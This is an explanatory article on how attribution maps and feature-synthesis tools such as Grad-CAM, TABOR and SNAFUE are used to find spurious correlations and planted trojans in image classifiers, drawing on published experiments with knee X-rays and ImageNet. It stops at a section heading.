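# Feature synthesis and attribution maps as tools for finding unknown spurious correlations in image classifiers

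## What is an unknown spurious correlation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or grades of a disease. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labeled examples sets their adjustable numbers, called parameters. A classifier can do well on its examples by relying on something in the images unrelated to the task, and the people who check it may have no reason to suspect this. Two families of tools might expose such reliance. Attribution maps score the parts of a given image by their influence on the classifier's output, and feature synthesis constructs new images that trigger an output the investigator chooses. Experimenters have tested both, mostly since 2020, by deliberately building a fault into a classifier and checking whether the tools reveal it.

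### A knee X-ray and a hospital tag

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a trained network that a hospital plans to use for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag, a short text label on the film. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks with this fault, using a public set of X-rays graded from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren and Lawrence scale for osteoarthritis. The five grades are the classes. For each X-ray, the network computes an output score for every grade and predicts the grade with the highest score.

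Training used 5,778 of the X-rays. An optimization procedure repeatedly compared the network's scores with the correct grades and adjusted the parameters to reduce the average error. Another 826 X-rays were validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a network but not to adjust the parameters. The remaining 1,656 were test data, used for a final estimate of accuracy.

Adebayo and colleagues created the fault by making the tag correlate with Grade 2. The optimization procedure has no information about which clues are medical. Using the tag to predict Grade 2 lowers the average error, just as using bone spurs or a narrowed joint would, and the tag is a much easier pattern to compute.

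The tag is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Deciding whether a connection is meaningful takes a radiologist, because statistics alone cannot distinguish a tag from a bone spur. The target class is the class the signal pushes the network towards, in this case Grade 2. An X-ray with the tag is a signal image, and one without it is a clean image. The spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a network trained on those data may or may not learn to rely on it. A network that does rely on the tag may misgrade patients with Grade 2 arthritis at a clinic that prints no tags, and will grade healthy knees as Grade 2 at a clinic that tags every X-ray.

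Other researchers call the same fault shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by responding to unrelated cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities using these names mostly cite their own members.

### Why validation accuracy can hide the fault

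Developers usually make the training, validation and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so a correlation that holds in one set holds in the others. If the tag appears on every Grade 2 film in the collection, a network that responds only to the tag will still classify every Grade 2 film in the validation set correctly.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on the toy problem of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels could each be used to classify the original pictures correctly, so accuracy on pictures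 of that kind could not show which rule the network had learned.

With real X-rays, a classifier's test score can even rise as it relies more on a spurious correlation. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, they assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both institutions had that same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two of them and 0.732 on patients from a third source, in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia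 came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two institutions but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana patients. The Indiana figures are rough because that data held only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the networks were partly recognizing the hospital. A separate network could identify the hospital almost without error, helped by a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

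Testing on data from elsewhere is the usual remedy, and it worked in that case, but it can miss a spurious correlation that also holds in the outside data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half of their performance on outside X-rays. Some of the remaining performance was probably spurious too, because the networks used patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both collections.

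### Three things an investigator may lack

A spurious correlation can be unknown in more than one way. The engineer may never have thought of the signal (hospital tags, for example), may lack images that contain it, or may not know which class it affects.

Suppose at first that she lacks none of these. She suspects the tag, has tagged films, and suspects Grade 2 in particular. Then she needs no special tool. She takes clean films that the network does not put in Grade 2, adds the tag, and counts how many predictions switch. Adebayo and colleagues call the result the spurious score:

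spurious score = P(prediction with the signal added = target class, given that the prediction on the clean image ≠ target class)

They accepted a network as reliant on a signal if its score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal they studied.

If she does not know the class, she adds the tag and watches all five outputs instead of one. This takes almost no extra work, even with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs common in such experiments. Not knowing the class is a bigger problem for someone who depends on the tools. An attribution map explains one output at a time, so a map for Grade 4 might not mark the tag. A synthesis tool needs a target output, so an investigator who must try a thousand of them has a thousand sets of pictures to look through.

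The engineer may suspect that the classifier relies on tags but have no tagged images to test this with, because her own clinic doesn't print tags. She can paste one in with an image editor. A scanner's signature is harder to fake because it may be spread faintly over the whole image. When Zech and colleagues divided chest films from the NIH into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify where the film came from. To test whether the classifier relies on a signature like this, she would probably have to obtain films from elsewhere.

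An engineer who doesn't already suspect a particular correlation has to come up with candidates to check, and there is no limit to how many there could be. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A doctor would have no reason to look for either in a knee X-ray. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the results to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and reports that when the researchers blocked one clue, the networks picked up another.

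An attribution map could give her the missing idea if tagged films are still among her files and she opens one, asks for the map for Grade 2, and takes the marked tag as a sign of trouble. Having the images doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the correlation. One of Zech and colleagues' networks separated Mount Sinai's emergency department films from its inpatient films without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, while going through the images by hand, that the emergency department's scanners stored their films in inverted colors.

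If the engineer has only clean X-rays, she may have no reason to suspect the tag. The network may miss more Grade 2 cases than it should, which would show her that something is wrong but not what. A tool that marks parts of existing images can't mark the tag, because none of her images contain it. A tool that builds images from the network itself might still produce something like a tag, and this is the main argument for synthesis. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that any method that depends on a dataset can only characterize a model's behavior on features that the dataset contains. In the full version of the problem, the engineer also doesn't know which class is involved.

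Experiments on unknown flaws differ in what they withhold. One of Adebayo and colleagues' measures compares explanations of clean images only, so it withholds both the images that contain the spurious signal and the idea of what the signal is. Casper and colleagues gave their synthesis tools no images with the signal, but specified the target class.

### Why researchers plant flaws

Nobody knows in advance which spurious correlations an ordinary network has learned, so a tool that flags nothing may have missed one, and the network may not depend on a feature that the tool does flag. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents an automatic method that linked graffiti to the class "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet, and it supports these findings by showing that they agree with earlier work. DeGrave and colleagues went further and tested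 their finding by experiment. Their attribution maps often highlighted the small markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray, so they swapped these markers between images and confirmed that the network's output changed.

Experimenters can remove the doubt by planting a flaw. They train a model to depend on a signal they choose, so they know the right answer before running any tool. Many also train a normal model, without the planted flaw, to see whether a tool reports a flaw when there is none. To plant an ordinary spurious correlation, they arrange the training data and leave the labels correct, as with a tag on Grade 2 films. This can be done without altering any images. In *SpurBreast*, Won and colleagues (2025) chose which breast MRI patients went into the training and validation sets so that a feature such as ethnicity lined up with the presence of a tumor.

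A trojan, or backdoor, is a flaw planted in a model so that a trigger makes it give a chosen wrong output. Casper and colleagues pasted a smiley emoji into roughly one in every 3,000 training photographs and relabeled those photographs "bullfrog". The trained model then classified validation photographs as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when the smiley was inserted, whatever else they showed. A trigger can also be a style applied to the whole image, such as a jellybean texture, or an object naturally present in the scene, such as a fork.

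The tag appears on correctly labelled films, but the smiley is paired with false labels, so it has to override everything else in the photograph. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be particularly strong associations. Validation misses the tag because the validation films carry it too, and misses the smiley because ordinary validation photographs don't contain one. After Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans, accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

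### Detection, localization and identification

Finding a flaw can mean detecting, localizing or identifying it. Detection is recognizing that a model is flawed, as when the engineer refuses to deploy the network. Localization is finding which inputs, or which part of an input, are involved, such as the patch of film where the tag sits. Identification is naming the signal, which the engineer must do to remove the tag from the training data. An engineer who rejects a flawed network for the wrong reason has detected the flaw without identifying it. Similarly, an attribution map can mark the right patch without showing whether the lettering, its brightness or its sharp edges raise the score.

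Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that marks the regions of an image behind a prediction, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They tested it on a classifier deliberately trained on 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and no husky. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labeled a wolf. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Adebayo and colleagues cite this as one of the demonstrations that made explanations seem an effective check for spurious signals. But the students were looking at snowy pictures and had only two classes to consider, and 12 of them had thought of snow before they saw any explanations.

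## How do attribution maps and synthesis tools produce their pictures?

Most attribution maps and synthesis tools start from the same calculation, which measures how a class score would respond to small changes in an image's pixels. An attribution tool performs this calculation on an image the investigator already has and displays the result. A synthesis tool repeats it hundreds of times, changing the pixels a little after each round, until the network responds strongly to the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early version of each, using a single network trained on ImageNet.

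Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let x_i be one of those values. Let f_c(x) be the network's raw score for class c, such as Grade 2 for a knee X-ray. Most networks then convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step known as softmax.

### Maps from gradients

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient:

input gradient_i = ∂f_c(x) / ∂x_i

Each value is the rate at which the score would rise if pixel i became slightly brighter. The backpropagation algorithm computes the values for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network from the score. Training uses the same algorithm to find the effect of each parameter.

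Simonyan and colleagues justify the method by comparing the network to a simpler classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its weights show exactly how much each pixel affects the score. Near any given image x, a weighted sum approximates a deep network's score, and the gradient supplies the weights. The map therefore describes the network's behavior only for images nearly identical to x.

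Raw gradient maps look speckled, with bright dots scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply from one image to the next. They changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and average the maps:

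SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ_k ∂f_c(x + ε_k) / ∂x_i

Here ε_k is the noise added to copy k. The user chooses its standard deviation, and 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values gave the best-looking maps. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues judged these maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, so their results show that SmoothGrad maps look cleaner but not that they are more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traced part of the remaining speckle to SmoothGrad's added noise, which pushes some pixels outside the range of values that an image can have.

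How a program displays a map also affects what a viewer notices. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet by showing absolute values, but this makes a pixel that lowers the score look the same as one that raises it. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the program caps those values, the map can be almost entirely black.

Gradients have another problem, called saturation, which averaging does not solve. Suppose the Grade 2 score climbs steeply as a hospital tag brightens from black to dark gray, then stays level as the tag brightens to white. On a film with a white tag, slightly changing the tag's brightness does not affect the score, so the gradient there is zero, even though removing the tag would lower the score a great deal.

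Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deal with saturation by following the score over a longer distance. The user picks a baseline image x′, often plain black, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from black. Along the way, it passes through the stretch where the tag is still dim and the score is still climbing, so the tag gets credit for the climb. The attributions also obey a rule called completeness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes out as

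Σ_i IG_i = f_c(x) − f_c(x′)

The method's pixel attributions add up exactly to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. Many different sets of attributions satisfy this property, which is called completeness.

Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, the black letters on a white tag get none, however much the network depends on them. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by pixel values can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, even where the gradients contain no edge.

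Guided backpropagation changes the backward calculation instead. Convolutional networks contain many units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Let z be the input to such a unit, and let g be the derivative of the class score with respect to its output. The two procedures send different values back to the earlier layers:

ordinary backpropagation: g if z > 0, otherwise 0

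guided backpropagation: g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

The extra condition discards every unit whose activity lowers the score. The resulting map shows features that contribute positively, usually with crisp outlines, but it is no longer the gradient of the class score. In Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but seemed the worst at distinguishing classes. When an image contained two objects of different classes, the maps for the two classes differed less than with the other methods. An investigator who wants to know why a film got Grade 2 rather than Grade 3 needs the maps for the two grades to differ.

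### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. As Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, describe it, Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of the final convolutional layer, weighting each by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. In the usual version, the weight a_k is the average of ∂f_c/∂A_k over all positions in feature map A_k, and the method sets negative totals to zero:

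Grad-CAM(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(u, v))

A position (u, v) is bright if filters that raise the score for class c responded strongly there. ResNet-50, used in many of the experiments on planted flaws, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid at this layer, and the program then enlarges the grid to cover the photograph. The resulting map is coarse, so it can mark the corner that holds a tag but cannot trace the lettering. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map.

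Occlusion needs no gradients. The user covers one region of the image at a time, typically with a gray square, and records how far the score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used it in 2013 to find which parts of a scene mattered to a classifier:

occlusion_j = f_c(x) − f_c(x with region j covered)

Hiding one region at a time takes a separate prediction for each region, so sliding a 16-pixel square across a 224-pixel photograph without overlaps takes 196 predictions. Saturation is less of a problem because the method measures the effect of a real change to the image. LIME, the method in the husky experiment, also hides parts of the image, but it hides many at once in random combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

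Casper and colleagues (2023) note that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features. The formula suggests why. A square much larger than the tag also hides other parts of the film, and a square much smaller leaves most of the tag visible. If a film carries two tags and either is enough for Grade 2, covering one doesn't change the score, so the map marks neither.

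### What an attribution map needs

All six methods need an image and an output class. Some also need a setting, such as the amount of noise, the baseline or the size of the square, but none needs labels or a second network. Programs often explain whichever class the network predicted, as Denain and Steinhardt did in all their experiments. On a tagged film that would usually be Grade 2, the right class, but on a clean film it could be any grade.

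To check for a visible spurious signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the signal, and for the class the signal is aligned with. Each formula only assigns numbers to parts of the input x, so on a film without a tag, a map could at most mark the blank corner where a tag would go.

### Building an image that maximizes a score

Feature synthesis, in its basic form, searches for the image with the highest score:

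x* = argmax_x [f_c(x) − R(x)]

Here argmax_x means the image x that makes the quantity in brackets as large as possible, and R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty on images that the investigator considers uninformative. The search starts from a blank or random image, computes the gradient of the whole bracketed quantity with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the total, and repeats. Training also proceeds in small steps, but it changes the network's parameters instead of the image. The user supplies the network and a class, and needs no images.

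Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as their penalty. They maximized the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because an image can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Their pictures were less clear when they maximized the probability.

The search needs a regularizer for two reasons. First, raw scores have no fixed upper limit, so the optimization may keep increasing the contrast instead of changing what the picture shows. Second, a huge number of images get a high score, and most of them look like noise to a person. An adversarial input is one constructed to make a network give a wrong answer. When the optimization can change each pixel freely, the adversarial changes it finds typically look like random or faintly textured noise. An engineer who found that a certain kind of noise produced "Grade 2" would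 not know what to remove from the training data.

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x(u, v) − x(u+1, v)| + |x(u, v) − x(u, v+1)|

Total variation is high for static and low for a picture made of smooth areas. Many tools also shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step to disfavor patterns that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

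A regularizer relies on an assumption about what flaws look like. If the trigger is a fine texture, a penalty on abrupt changes may suppress it. A strong regularizer can also fill a picture with sensible-looking details that the network does not depend on. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry by Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation, that deliberately uses a weak regularizer for this reason. It adjusts the pixels directly and applies only small penalties and random transformations, though people may find the resulting pictures harder to recognize.

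Tagade and Rumbelow also found that maximizing the class score tended to bring out the strong natural features of a class and obscure subtler ones, such as trojans. In a network with a smiley trojan, for example, either a smiley or an actual bullfrog can produce a high score for "bullfrog". They replaced the score with a measure based on cosine similarity and added a term that rewards differences among the pictures in a batch, but the natural features still tended to dominate.

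### Feature visualization and caricatures

Feature visualization applies this search to a class output or to a neuron inside the network. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues tried two ways of representing the image, both of which steer the search away from noise without an explicit penalty.

In the Fourier version, the search adjusts the strengths of a set of waves, from broad to fine, that add up to the image. These waves can produce any picture that pixels can, but changing the strength of one wave alters the whole image, so broad patterns emerge more easily than when the search adjusts each pixel separately.

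The other version uses a small pattern-producing network, or CPPN, that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color:

x(u, v) = h_θ(u, v)

The search adjusts the CPPN's parameters, θ, not the pixels directly. The CPPN usually gives nearby coordinates similar colors, so its pictures tend to consist of smooth curves and areas of color. A small network of this kind can't easily produce static, which requires unrelated values at neighboring pixels.

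A synthesis tool can visualize a class output by maximizing f_c, or an inner neuron by maximizing that neuron's activation. To visualize inner neurons, the investigator first has to choose among thousands of them. Casper and colleagues ran validation images through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, one at a time. They then visualized the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class's score the most on average.

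This selection procedure may make a trigger harder to find. Ordinary validation images rarely contain the trigger, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would have an activation of zero on nearly all of them. Doubling zero changes nothing, so the procedure would instead select neurons that respond to ordinary features of the class.

A caricature starts from an existing image and exaggerates whatever one layer of the network responds to in it. Denain and Steinhardt define it as

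caricature(x) = argmax_x′ [f_ℓ(x′) · f_ℓ(x)]

Here f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in layer ℓ, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The new image x′ gets a high total if it strongly activates the same units as the original. The search also uses regularization and random transformations. Denain and Steinhardt ran it for 512 steps on each image.

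Making a caricature requires an image but no output class. The caricature is a new picture, but it depends on the user's images much as an attribution map does. The activations from a clean film determine what its caricature exaggerates, and nothing in the formula favors adding a tag.

### Masks and patches

The remaining tools build a small addition that changes the prediction when inserted into other images. This addition is closer to a trigger than a whole image is. The user needs some images to insert it into, but they can all be clean.

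*TABOR* (2019) introduced a tool of the same name for recovering the triggers of trojans. The tool describes a candidate trigger with two grids the size of the image. A mask M gives its shape and location, with 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern Δ gives its colors. Inserting the candidate into a clean image x produces

x_t = x ⊙ (1 − M) + Δ ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies values at the same position. The tool then adjusts M and Δ to minimize

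L(f(x_t), target class) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

The loss L is small when the network assigns x_t to the target class. The four penalties came from a study of wrong answers that an earlier version of the method gave on traffic signs:

- R₁ penalizes triggers that cover too much of the image.
- R₂ penalizes scattered ones, using squared differences between neighboring pixels.
- R₃ penalizes triggers that work by hiding the main object. It blanks out the masked region and measures how far the network is from recognizing the true class, so the tool needs correct labels for its clean images.
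- R₄ measures whether the trigger produces the target class on its own, without the rest of the image. This trims away surplus pixels around the real trigger.

The search returns a mask and pattern for every class, even in a network with no trojan. A user who doesn't know the target class therefore runs it on all the classes and looks for one whose recovered trigger is unusually compact and effective.

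*TABOR* targets only trojans inserted on purpose. It treats triggers that arise naturally in training as false alarms and uses penalties meant to eliminate them. But some of those false alarms could reveal the accidental dependence an engineer is looking for, such as one on hospital tags. The penalties are also designed for compact triggers that do not hide the main object. To apply the tool to style triggers, which alter the entire picture, Casper and colleagues had to replace the learned mask with a uniform one and relax the penalties.

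An adversarial patch can go anywhere in an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, devised it as an attack that an attacker could print as a sticker. They looked for the patch p that gives the highest probability of the chosen class c, averaged over many insertions:

p* = argmax_p E[log P(c | A(p, x, l, t))]

The function A transforms the patch by t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes it into image x at location l. E is the average over randomly chosen images, locations and transformations, so the search favors patches that work on any background. In one demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

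A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a network trained to give one label per photograph learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Adversarial patches are therefore hard to interpret as evidence of a flaw, because a patch might reveal a spurious signal or might exaggerate the target class itself.

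Casper and colleagues added a total variation penalty when they tested adversarial patches on trojans. Some trojans in their benchmark work only on images from a particular source class. For example, a green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an "orangutan". For these trojans, they inserted the candidate patches into images from the source class. The tools were therefore given both the source and target classes, information that an investigator facing an unknown flaw would not have.

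### Patches from an image generator

Optimizing a patch pixel by pixel still tends to produce intricate patterns that are hard to describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) addressed this by having an image generator draw the patch. A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, and its intermediate activations are called latents. Changing the latents alters shapes, colors and textures, so the patch is more likely to contain something a person can describe.

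The method leaves the generator's parameters fixed and looks for a change δ to its latents:

minimize over δ: E[L(f(A(x, δ, t, l)), c)] + R

The average is taken over images, transformations and locations, as with Brown and colleagues' patch. The loss L is small when the network gives the target class c. The regularizer R always includes total variation, and up to three more terms "disguise" the patch. One uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, to reward realism. Another rewards patches that a separate classifier confidently assigns to some class. The last penalizes patches that this classifier assigns to the target class, which makes the method less likely to produce a picture of a fly when the target class is "fly".

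In one example, Casper and colleagues tried to make a network classify bees as flies. A patch optimized pixel by pixel was a dense pattern with no recognizable object, while the generator's patch showed colored circles. They guessed that the circles caused the error and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, which they call a copy/paste attack. The network classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. A synthetic patch may work through some detail that people don't notice, so only a test with a separate image can show that the part people can describe has the effect.

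In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant that finetunes the generator, which means training its parameters further. The original method has to run a new search for every patch, but the finetuned generator can quickly produce a range of adversarial patches for the investigator to screen, keeping the most effective. These patches also look different from those made by changing the latents.

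Two entries in the 2024 competition extended these ideas. Yun and colleagues' RFLA-Gen2 finetunes a generator and compares the trojaned network's predictions with those of a normal model, since a trojan may cause confusion between the target class and classes that resemble the trigger. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, first optimizes a rough patch, penalizing resemblance to the target class. It then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to describe the patch in text. The patch and description guide a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, in drawing a cleaner version. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic of the featured entries. But the added realism comes partly from the description and the diffusion model, so a mistaken description could lead to a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

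### SNAFUE's search through real images

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the step from a synthetic patch to a real object. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), uses synthetic patches as a guide for searching a large collection of real images. It has five steps:

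1. **Make synthetic patches.** The method creates 30 patches for the target class by changing a generator's latents, and keeps the 10 that most increase the network's confidence in that class.
2. **Embed everything.** It runs the 10 synthetic patches and 265,457 natural ones through the network under investigation, and records the activations in the penultimate layer. This list of activations is the patch's embedding. Two patches with similar embeddings have similar effects on the class scores, even if people see no resemblance.
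3. **Rank by similarity.** It compares each natural embedding u with each synthetic embedding v by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is high when the two lists have the same proportions.
4. **Filter and shortlist.** It removes any natural patch for which the target class is among the network's ten highest-scoring classes, because a picture of the target class would reveal nothing. From the rest, it takes the 300 most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
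5. **Screen.** It pastes each of the 300 at random locations into 50 source images and keeps the 10 that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

Testing every natural patch on 50 source images would take about 13 million predictions for each attack. The ranking reduces this to 15,000 by narrowing the patches to a shortlist of 300. The network needs to process the natural patches only once, because the same embeddings can be reused for every target class. Most of the computing time goes into making the synthetic patches. Casper and colleagues describe the numbers of patches as arbitrary.

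Before ranking, SNAFUE adjusts the synthetic embeddings. An activation that varies widely among the 10 synthetic patches is probably not what makes them work, so the method reduces its weight. For activation j, the weight is

w_j = max(0, 1 − s_j / m_j)

where m_j is the mean of activation j over the 10 patches and s_j is its standard deviation. The method also multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the patch fooled the network. As published, this adjustment has little effect. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of an embedding, so the multiplication only matters for patches that get a weight of zero.

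The natural patches came from public collections of photographs and surface textures. (The listed sizes add up to about 20,000 fewer than the stated total.) The patches need no labels, and none has to be a known example of the flaw. The pool does have to contain something resembling the trigger, because SNAFUE can only return pictures from the pool. This places it between the two families. Like attribution maps, it is limited to existing images, but the pool can be far larger and more varied than the investigator's own data and need not relate to the task. An engineer could fill it with photographs of printed labels without suspecting any particular label.

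SNAFUE can miss a trigger even when it is in the pool. When Casper and colleagues added their four patch triggers to the pool, SNAFUE included the right one among its final ten images in only two of the four cases. The filter can also fail to remove pictures of the target class. In a search for patches that would make the classifier label a hippopotamus as an "Indian elephant", it let through photographs of African elephants. Even consistent results can be ambiguous. The images from one search shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which of these mattered.

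Other results were easy to interpret. For example, SNAFUE returned pictures of cats for envelopes misclassified as "carton". A person has to look at the ten images and decide what they have in common.

### Requirements and outputs

Only RFLA-Gen2 needs a normal model to produce its pictures. A normal model can still help an investigator judge the pictures from other methods. For example, Denain and Steinhardt compared the maps and caricatures of each suspect network with those of 12 normal ones. In the table, "class" means the output class that the user has to choose.

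| Method | Images the user supplies | Class | Image generator | Normal model | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The image to explain | Yes | No | No | Score's sensitivity to each pixel |
| SmoothGrad | The image to explain | Yes | No | No | Average sensitivity over noisy copies |
| Integrated gradients | The image to explain and a baseline | Yes | No | No | Each pixel's share of the change in score from the baseline |
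| Guided backpropagation | The image to explain | Yes | No | No | Sharp map of features that raise the score |
| Grad-CAM | The image to explain | Yes | No | No | Coarse map of regions that raise the score |
| Occlusion | The image to explain | Yes | No | No | Fall in score when each region is covered |
| Feature visualization, class output | None | Yes | No | No | New image with a high class score |
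| Feature visualization, inner neurons | Validation images, to choose neurons | Yes, to choose neurons | No | No | One new image per neuron |
| Caricature | The image to exaggerate | No | No | No | New image that exaggerates a layer's response |
| TABOR | Clean images with labels | Yes, or try all | No | No | Mask and color pattern of a possible trigger |
| Adversarial patch | Source images | Yes | No | No | Patch optimized pixel by pixel |
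| Robust feature-level adversary | Source images | Yes | Yes | No | Patch with describable features |
| Finetuned generator | Source images | Yes | Yes | No | Generator that produces many such patches |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Source images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Patches selected partly by comparing the two networks |
| SNAFUE | Source images and a large unlabeled pool | Yes | Yes | No | Ten real images that push predictions towards the class |

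## Do attribution maps reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects?

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested four of these attribution methods (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) on networks with planted flaws. They concluded that the maps would not expose a flaw to an engineer who was not looking for it. Three of the four researchers had published a more encouraging result in 2020, but in that experiment they knew what the spurious signal was.

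### An earlier success with a known signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they tested the network on backgrounds with no animal in them, it labeled sky as bird and bamboo as dog 97% of the time, so it had learned the spurious correlation.

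They ran 15 attribution methods on pictures with these backgrounds and compared each map with a mask, an image of what a correct map should look like. The plain mask assigns all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask gives more weight to the parts of the sky that the method marks most strongly in its own map of the same background without an animal.

The comparison used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise score below 0.00023, and two unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

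All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted mask, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identified the background. But this was an easy test, because the weighted mask contains the method's own output. A method can score well by giving the background the same map whether or not an animal stands in front of it. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored highest on the weighted mask (0.98) but only 0.075 on the plain one. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the plain mask, which is better evidence that their maps favored the background.

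The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the flawed network and 4 for a normal one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

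Most participants reported that the flawed network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the network. They were more reluctant to recommend a network trained on mislabeled pictures, which received median ratings of 1 or 2, but they based that judgment mostly on its wrong predictions rather than on the maps.

### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

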